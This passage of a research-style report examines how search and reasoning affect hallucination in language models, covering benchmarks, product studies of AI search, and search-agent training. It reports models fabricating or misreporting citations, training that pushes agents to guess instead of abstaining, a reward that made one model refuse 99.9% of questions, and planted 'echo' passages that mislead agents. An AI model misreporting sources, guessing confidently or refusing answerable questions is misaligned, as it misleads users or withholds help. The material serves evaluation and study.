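Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average by 5.0 points, and search lowered it by another 15.6. Search halved the average for Opus.

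The table has no run of GPT-5.2 with search but no reasoning, so it doesn't directly compare search alone with reasoning alone. If reasoning improved the average by the same 5 points with search as without, search alone would average about 43%. For search alone to do no better than reasoning alone, reasoning would have to improve the average by 15.6 points once the model could search, three times as much as it did without search. That is possible, since a model has to interpret what it finds, but search was probably the stronger remedy here.

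The questions also varied somewhat between runs, because only the opening ones were fixed and each follow-up depended on the model's previous answer. A detailed answer may lead to a harder follow-up than a vague one. This shouldn't matter much for the large differences in research and medicine, but it is another reason not to read much into small ones.

Contrary to the general pattern, hallucination rates were higher with search in two cases, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in law and by 3.3 points for Opus in programming. Both increases are small enough that they could be due to chance, particularly since errors within a conversation tend to occur together. About two thirds of the extra failures for Opus were in Elixir, a less common programming language. GPT-5.2's rate in programming halved with search, so search can help with programming questions.

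Law had the lowest rates of the three claim-based subjects when models answered without search. The questions include bar exam problems, which depend on established rules and well-known cases, so models probably remember much of what they need. If so, search had less missing knowledge to supply. Search alone also did nothing to stop a model from overstating what a case decided.

Reasoning also produced uneven results. It lowered GPT-5's average failure rate from 71.8% to 64.8% but slightly raised that of DeepSeek's model, from 75.8% to 76.8%. In programming, the DeepSeek model's failure rate rose from 67.8% to 74.6%. Even for GPT-5.2, reasoning raised the failure rate in Python from 22.7% to 30.0%, while lowering it in the other three programming languages.

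Fan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only in law and without search.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 |
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 |
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 |

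Most of GPT-5.2's gain came from going from no reasoning to a little, as in the closed-book tests on SimpleQA. For Opus, extra effort produced more claims with about the same error rate. Multiplying the error rates by the number of claims gives roughly 550 hallucinated claims at low effort and 650 at high effort. High effort also produced more supported claims, but it doesn't help a reader who wants a short, reliable answer.

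At high effort and without search, GPT-5.2 had a lower hallucination rate in law (25.7%) than either model with search. A firm asking such a model about settled law might therefore gain more from high effort than from search, though it would still need search for recent decisions.

Using a newer model can reduce hallucination as much as adding reasoning or search. Without either, GPT-5.2 averaged 13.0 points lower than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. All the models in the test came out in 2025, so the levels in these tables are too high to describe current models. The differences between settings are a better guide, though newer models may also make better use of search.

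### Invented references and misreported sources

A model can get a citation wrong either by inventing the source or its details, or by citing a real source for something the source does not state. Fan and colleagues report separate rates for these two failures in the research questions. Many claims count toward both rates, because a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim.

| Setting | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails |
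|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the bad references for both models. It was much less effective against unsupported content, especially for GPT-5.2.

Some claims cite a real source correctly but misreport what it says. Their share is the share of claims that fail either check minus the share with bad references. It barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 47.2% of all claims to 46.2%, but halved for Opus, from 45.4% to 22.6%.

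The number of correctly cited claims also grew, so another way to look at the result is to ask how often a claim with a good reference was wrong about its content:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 66% | 49% |
| Opus 4.5 | 74% | 24% |

Search made a correct citation more likely to support the claim, but when GPT-5.2 cited a real paper correctly, the paper still failed to support the claim about half the time.

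The errors that remain are also harder to notice. Without search, 37% of GPT-5.2's hallucinated claims had a bad reference, compared with only 12% with search. Readers can often detect a bad reference by looking up the title, but to find the other errors they have to read the cited paper. The two students who checked the judge needed around ten hours for about 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim, and few users will spend that long on each sentence of an answer.

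Many of these failures may occur because the model never sees the full paper, rather than because it can't read one. Research papers are often available mainly as PDFs, and according to Fan and colleagues, the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they found. A model in that position may have only an abstract or a few lines from a search page, and it fills in the methods and results from memory or by guessing. The system has found the right document but not the right passage, so it fails one of the conditions for a correct answer.

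The choice of sources probably explains part of the gap between the models. Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages than GPT-5.2, which more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia entry is short, accessible to software and easy to summarise, so a model is less likely to misreport it. The lower rate for Opus may therefore come from easier sources as well as more accurate reading. Each model also used its own company's search tool, and the tools may differ in how much text they return.

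A model that never saw the relevant page needs its full text. If it had the page and still added unsupported details, each claim needs to be checked against the source, which takes more computation but no new evidence. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better reading of documents to make unsupported details in cited answers less common. They are less optimistic about obscure facts because new ones keep appearing.

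In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation, and some incorrect references reappeared. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first research answers, GPT-5.2 with reasoning repeated 19 of 152, and Opus repeated 10 of 256. Once a reference is in the conversation, it is part of the text the model answers from, so a system should check citations before they enter the conversation and not only at the end. In programming, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, probably because users' requests became narrower.

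### Obscure questions with old answers

HalluHard is a weak test of freshness. Its research papers date from 2023 or earlier and its medical guidelines from before 2023, because Fan and colleagues wanted sources that the models could have seen in training. The answers are old but often obscure, so the benchmark mainly tests niche facts that documents contain.

Fan and colleagues also exclude retrieval errors, such as returning irrelevant documents, and outdated training data from their definition of hallucination, on the grounds that these involve different abilities. Suppose a model finds a guideline from 2019, reports it accurately and cites it correctly. The claim should pass even if a newer guideline has reversed the advice. This case can be worse than the ones HalluHard counts, since in HoH an outdated passage did more harm than no passage. A search tool that halves hallucination on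 HalluHard may help less with a question about last month's drug warning. It may also help more, because a model without search would have no information about the warning.

To see when models guess, Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure things and others about things that don't exist. One asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a painting by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents the maker of a made-up artwork. Models abstained more often on questions about invented things and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The training text probably includes something about a real but little-known painting, which makes an answer seem possible but isn't enough to get it right.

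Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain considerably more on such questions, especially the obscure ones, but made DeepSeek's model abstain less. This agrees with the mixed closed-book results, so developers can't assume reasoning will make a model more cautious when a search comes back empty.

### How search products treat their sources

Studies of products with search show how often such errors reach ordinary users, though nobody outside the companies can switch the search off to compare. In the largest such study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and obtained 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the overview cited.

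| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| Contradicted | 2.7% |
| Not addressed | 7.0% |

In total, 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. In one contradicted claim, the overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, while a cited page said that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. The misreported papers in HalluHard involve the same kind of error.

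The 7.0% is less certain than the rest because Xu and colleagues could not collect text from Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms, which supplied about 14% of the citations. A claim that only a video supports would count as not addressed. The total could also be too low because of other errors. In a check of 100 verdicts, the model's only two mistakes favored the overviews. It also missed about 17% of the facts when splitting the text into claims.

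The tests differ too much to rank the systems, even though 11% is much lower than the 30% for Opus with search. Xu and colleagues accept a claim if any of the cited pages supports it, and the median overview cites eight. They also accept support in broader terms, whereas HalluHard's judge rejects partial support. Half of the searches were about sports, where many pages report the same result, while HalluHard's questions are about papers that few people have read.

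At first sight, 11% is also hard to reconcile with Oumi's finding that more than half of the correct overviews were not fully supported. The difference is mostly one of counting. An overview contains about 13 claims on average. If each had an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, all 13 would have support in only about 22% of overviews:

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

Unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews, so the real share should be higher. Oumi's 44% for correct overviews is therefore plausible. A company can describe the same product as 89% supported if it counts claims, or as mostly flawed if it counts answers. The rate per claim is more useful to someone who needs one fact, while the rate per answer is more useful to someone who copies the whole text.

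Better sources did not make the overviews more faithful. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same page. But the quality of an overview's sources had almost no correlation (0.045) with how well its claims were supported. The scores cover only about 60% of the citations, and because they rate whole sites, they can't show whether a particular page was clear or relevant. Still, a model can misreport Reuters as easily as a blog, so improving only the list of sources is unlikely to eliminate this kind of error.

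Source quality may matter more for whether an answer is true, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports that accurate overviews in Oumi's data cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

Google also decides whether to show an overview, which is a form of abstention by the system instead of the model. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the others. They were rarer than average for politics (7.5%) but not for health (26.6%). Google says it shows overviews when it is confident in their quality, so the 11% applies to searches that its system chose to answer. If Google showed overviews for more searches, the rate could rise without any change in the model. The effect may be modest, since Xu and colleagues found no clear link between how often overviews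 appeared for a subject and how well their claims were supported.

An older test, reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in March 2025, examined whether AI search tools could identify the source of an excerpt. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. The tools had to give the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The testers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

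The tools were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer accurately. Some fabricated links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites instead of the original. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, so an article may have been missing from a tool's index even though Google had it, and the tool should then have declined to answer. A wrong answer in this test can come from poor coverage, a failed search or a guess. The tools have also changed a great deal since early 2025. The fabricated links are the easiest of these faults to fix, because ordinary software can open a link and check that the quoted words are on the page before the user sees the answer. That check would not have caught the claim about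 Artemis II, where the link worked and the page was accurate.

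## Systems that reason while they search

Newer search systems combine retrieval and reasoning in a loop. The model reasons about what it needs, searches, reads the results and reasons again. A basic RAG system searches once before the model starts writing, so one bad query can ruin the answer. In a loop, the model can react to what it finds. *A Survey of RAG-Reasoning Systems in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how reasoning improves each stage of retrieval and how retrieved text supplies facts that the reasoning lacks. Researchers call a system that runs this loop a search agent, or a deep-research agent if it also writes a long report with citations.

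### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. Boris Becker won in 1986 and Pat Cash in 1987, and Wikipedia gave both years for the museum. If the corpus also holds the Daily Gleaner's report of the opening, a good agent could proceed like this:

1. It decides whether to search. The model remembers the champions but is unsure about the museum, so it searches.
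2. It splits the question in two: when the museum opened, and who won Wimbledon that year.
3. It writes a query for the first part, such as "Bob Marley Museum Kingston opening date".
4. It reads the Wikipedia article and finds both years.
5. It judges that this is not enough, because the two years have different champions.
6. It searches again, this time for newspaper reports from 1986 and 1987, and finds the Gleaner's report of 12 May 1986.
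7. It weighs the disagreement and prefers a report from the day after the event to a later summary.
8. It answers "Boris Becker" and cites the report.

If the Gleaner's report were missing from the corpus, the first five steps would stay the same, but the sixth would return only travel pages that give one year or the other without a source. These pages may have copied one another, so counting them would not show which year is right, and neither would further reasoning. The agent should reply that its sources disagree about the year the museum opened, and that the answer is Becker if it was 1986 and Cash if it was 1987.

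The first step matters mainly for efficiency. In *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues treat deciding when not to search as the most important efficiency decision.

### How developers train the loop

A model prompted to search may do it badly. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

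In each attempt, the model first reasons in writing. If it needs information, it writes a query between two markers. When software detects the closing marker, it runs the search and inserts the results into the text. The model then continues from there. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for individual queries. In one version, called GRPO, the model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Queries that tend to lead to right answers therefore become more common. The training skips the retrieved passages, because the model did not write them and learning from them could make training unstable. On seven sets of questions, this method beat RAG baselines by an average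 of 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 3 billion.

Like ordinary test grading, this reward gives the model no reason to abstain, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Yang, Zeng and Li (*EchoSpec*, 2026) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method and asking it questions whose supporting passages they had deleted from the corpus. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate fell from 47% to 3–14%. The initial 47% did not reflect good judgement either, because the models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

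One remedy is to subtract a penalty for wrong answers, which gives the same threshold as in selective answering, but GRPO normally cancels out the penalty's size. Suppose a model abstains on three attempts at a question and answers wrongly on three. With a penalty of 0.1, the average score is −0.05, and every attempt is 0.05 away from it. GRPO divides these differences by their spread, also 0.05, so each abstention counts as +1 and each wrong answer as −1. A penalty of 10 gives the same values. In practice, a penalty of just 0.1 drove abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps, so Yang and colleagues removed the division.

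Training can also reward abstention. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed reward of 0.05 led one model to refuse 99.9% of questions, since refusing is much easier than searching. They then varied the reward by question, making it larger where an earlier version of the model usually failed. At their preferred setting, abstaining earns a higher average reward than answering only if the model would be right less than about a quarter of the time. This threshold applies before an adjustment that keeps the overall refusal rate on target.

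For a model first trained on example searches, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 28%, while correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. That is a good trade for most uses, but the improvement may not carry over to new conditions. When Yang and colleagues tested the released agent with its own prompt, they recorded no abstentions on questions whose evidence had been deleted.

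### What reasoning adds to a search

On the live web, a better score may come from a better model, a better search engine or a page that appeared last week. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes this uncertainty by using a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents. Its 830 very hard questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of web browsing. People checked that the corpus held the evidence for every question, an average of about six documents per question. Most of the other documents are distracting pages on related subjects.

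Each model then answered the questions with a keyword search and with a strong dense retriever. For each search, the model saw the start of the top five documents. The last two columns show results for the dense retriever.

| Model | Correct, keyword search | Correct, dense retriever | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 | $0.43 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 | $0.89 |
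| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 | $2.22 |
| gpt-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 | $0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 9.8 | $0.05 |

Changing only the retriever added 14 points to the scores of the two best models and more than doubled the scores of the other three. All five models are from 2025, so the pattern of gains is more useful than the exact scores.

The results also show how much reasoning improves the queries. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a single keyword query, the top 100 results included 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 wrote about 23 queries, which together returned at most 116 results and included 61.7% of them. With the dense retriever, the share rose from 47.7% to 79.0%. GPT-5 read about as many results as the single search returned, so nearly all of the gain came from better queries.

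More reasoning effort helped here, unlike in most of the closed-book tests. With the dense retriever, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B answered 24.9% of questions correctly at low effort and 42.9% at high effort, while its searches rose from about 2 to 18 per question.

Connecting the documents was much easier than finding them. When the researchers gave gpt-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5% of questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search. Part of the gap arose because the model saw only the start of each document when it searched, since adding a tool for opening whole documents raised its score to 43.6%.

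Reasoning also helps an agent compare sources, but only if it retrieves the right one. Yang and colleagues left the correct source in a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages and added eight paraphrases of a false answer. These "echoes" overturned 58–66% of the answers that three Qwen models and Search-R1 had previously got right. The echoes filled the top search results and led the agents to stop searching early. Search-R1's average fell from 2.5 searches per question to 1.9.

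In a closer analysis of one Qwen model and two trained versions of it, the agents adopted the false answer 25–34% of the time when they had retrieved the correct source and 70–85% of the time when they had not. Some of this difference may be because the correct source is easier to find for easy questions. Still, once the agents had the source, eight echoes of the false answer did no more harm than one.

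After training on corpora with echoes and deleted evidence, Qwen2.5-7B learned to search past the first results. Eight echoes then overturned 29% of its answers, down from 59% before training. Under those conditions, the share of all questions it answered correctly rose from 5.5% to only 17%.

Whether a system takes dates into account also depends on its documents. Ahmed and colleagues found that even large models rarely detected that old guidance had lapsed unless the prompt stated when. An agent can search for the notice that replaced an old rule, but it can't infer the date of the change from the old rule alone.

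### What reasoning cannot add

A system can't find a document it cannot access, however much it searches. BrowseComp-Plus can't measure this limit because it leaves out questions whose evidence could not be collected. *CORE* (2026) uses a variant that pairs the same questions with a web corpus built independently of the benchmark, so the corpus may not contain the evidence.

The clearest test of how much a system depends on its sources is to remove the document that contains the answer. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that was given 50 questions, each of which depended on one scientific paper, and then tested again on the same questions without those papers. Each of the three models used declined to answer 80–89% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The models answered the rest, some correctly from related documents or memory and others wrongly.

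This result is far better than that of the agents trained with the Search-R1 reward. The assistant reads a source document in full before it answers, and it has a separate way to report that a source is not in the corpus. The sample is small, but similar results across three models suggest that the loop's design can restore much of the caution that training removes.

A larger corpus does not necessarily help if the added documents lack the answer. Chen and colleagues added general web pages to their collection, bringing it to 9.8 million documents. With the dense retriever, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With keyword search, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, perhaps because the larger collection gave a better measure of which words are rare.

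### Where agents go wrong

An agent's final score does not show which step failed, so researchers have begun to audit the whole record of its work. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined six deep-research agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. It split each record into planned steps and individual claims and checked the claims against the retrieved pages. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the errors of two search agents, built on GPT-5-mini and the open-weight MiroThinker-30B. The table gives the range across agents in each audit. Its figures for the second audit are based on 100 BrowseComp questions.

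| Stage | Error | How often | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ignores a condition in the question | 4–28% of conditions | Zhan and colleagues |
| Planning | Takes a step that departs from the question | 0.4–4% of steps | Zhan and colleagues |
| Searching | Writes vague or badly aimed queries | 41–47% of questions | Yu and colleagues |
| Searching | Stops too early | 4–20% of questions | Yu and colleagues |
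| Reading | Relies on search snippets without opening pages | 17–20% of questions | Yu and colleagues |
| Reading | Overlooks useful evidence it has retrieved | 2–12% of questions | Yu and colleagues |
| Writing | Makes a claim that no retrieved page supports | 10–15% of claims | Zhan and colleagues |
| Writing | Cites a page that does not support the claim | 7–21% of claims | Zhan and colleagues |

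The percentages have different bases, so they can't be used to rank the stages. Zhan and colleagues chose 100 questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use. In the planning rows, the range covers only five agents because Grok does not show its plans.

Among the search agents, bad queries were the most common problem on BrowseComp, which fits the large effect of query writing in the fixed-corpus tests. Websites also blocked MiroThinker's access on 392 of its 4,666 steps (about 8%), a failure unrelated to the model's judgement.

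The most common error also varied by agent and test. On XBench-DS, a test of multi-step search, GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of 100 questions and MiroThinker on only 1. A flawed search can still reach the right answer: GPT-5-mini answered 41% correctly, although the judge found only 19 of its attempts free of errors. A rule that requires more searches would suit GPT-5-mini better than MiroThinker, but the additional queries would have to be good. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, eight echoes still overturned 55.5% of its correct answers.

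Yu and colleagues compared how two open frameworks wrote long reports across 100 tasks. One, running GPT-5, drifted from the user's request in 51 reports and added unsupported material in 25. The other, running Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 but added unsupported material in 80, often to fill a section for which it had found no evidence. The frameworks ran different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the framework or the model caused the difference. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) attributes about 28% of failures to misunderstood requests, shallow or narrow analysis and rigid plans, problems that checking citations would not catch.

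### How an early error spreads

Suppose the agent in the Wimbledon example accepts 1987 from a travel blog. It then searches for who won that year and finds several reliable pages that correctly list Pat Cash. The final answer cites good sources, and every step after the first is accurate. The later evidence seems to confirm the answer, although none of it covers when the museum opened.

Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2–1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier false claim. One such step can still decide the whole answer. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the work. This is weaker evidence of special harm from early errors than it appears. If errors were spread evenly and linked in random pairs, the earlier one would fall in the first third about 56% of the time:

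1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56

More concerning, early findings affect how agents treat later ones. The agents used far fewer passages from late searches, even when the quality of the results improved. They also neglected rare information. When highly relevant passages were grouped by similar content, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An agent can therefore easily miss a single page that corrects an early mistake, especially if many pages repeat the mistake.

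The best time to check a finding is before using it in the next query. In the example, the agent should look for a second independent source for the year, because the rest of the answer depends on it. Rechecking who won Wimbledon would add nothing.

### Costs and the choice of remedy

On BrowseComp-Plus, the five models in the table cost between $0.05 and $2.22 per question at 2025 prices. The total cost divided by the number of correct answers was $0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $0.62 for GPT-5 and $6.14 for Claude Opus 4. The better retriever cut GPT-5's cost per correct answer from $0.86 to $0.62, because the model needed fewer searches and got more answers right. These figures exclude the cost of running the retriever.

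For users, the time these systems take often matters more than the money they cost. MiroThinker averaged 42 to 62 steps per task across four benchmarks, and Dong and colleagues say deep-research agents take minutes to hours to run. That much time is reasonable for a literature review but wasteful for looking up a simple fact. In *Over-Searching*, high reasoning effort nearly tripled o4-mini's cost per correct response with almost no gain in accuracy.

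Agents also need a way to stop when a question has no answer. Zhan and colleagues gave each agent 25 answerable questions and 25 that they had altered so that they had no correct answer. Qwen's agent correctly rejected 72% of the altered questions and Salesforce's rejected 80%, but neither answered any answerable question correctly. Google's agent rejected none of the altered questions. OpenAI's scored 28% on each set.

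The table suggests a starting point for each type of question.

| Type of question | Example | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | Which date falls 90 days after 1 March? | Reasoning, with a calculator if needed | The question and basic rules determine the answer, so a search adds only cost |
| Well known | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | Brief reasoning, plus retrieval if the user needs a source | The model has probably learned the fact and may only need help recalling it |
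| Niche | When did the Bob Marley Museum open? | Both, or abstention if the search fails | The model may not know the fact, and finding the right page may take several queries |
| Recently changed | Who is the pope, a month after an election? | Retrieval, with enough reasoning to check dates | The model's training text may be too old, and search results may mix old and new pages |
| Disputed | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Both | The answer needs several independent sources and a fair account of why they differ |
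| Unanswerable | Who won the 2030 World Cup, asked in 2026? | Abstention, after a short search if the model is unsure | No source can contain the answer, and more searching may turn up something that merely looks like one |
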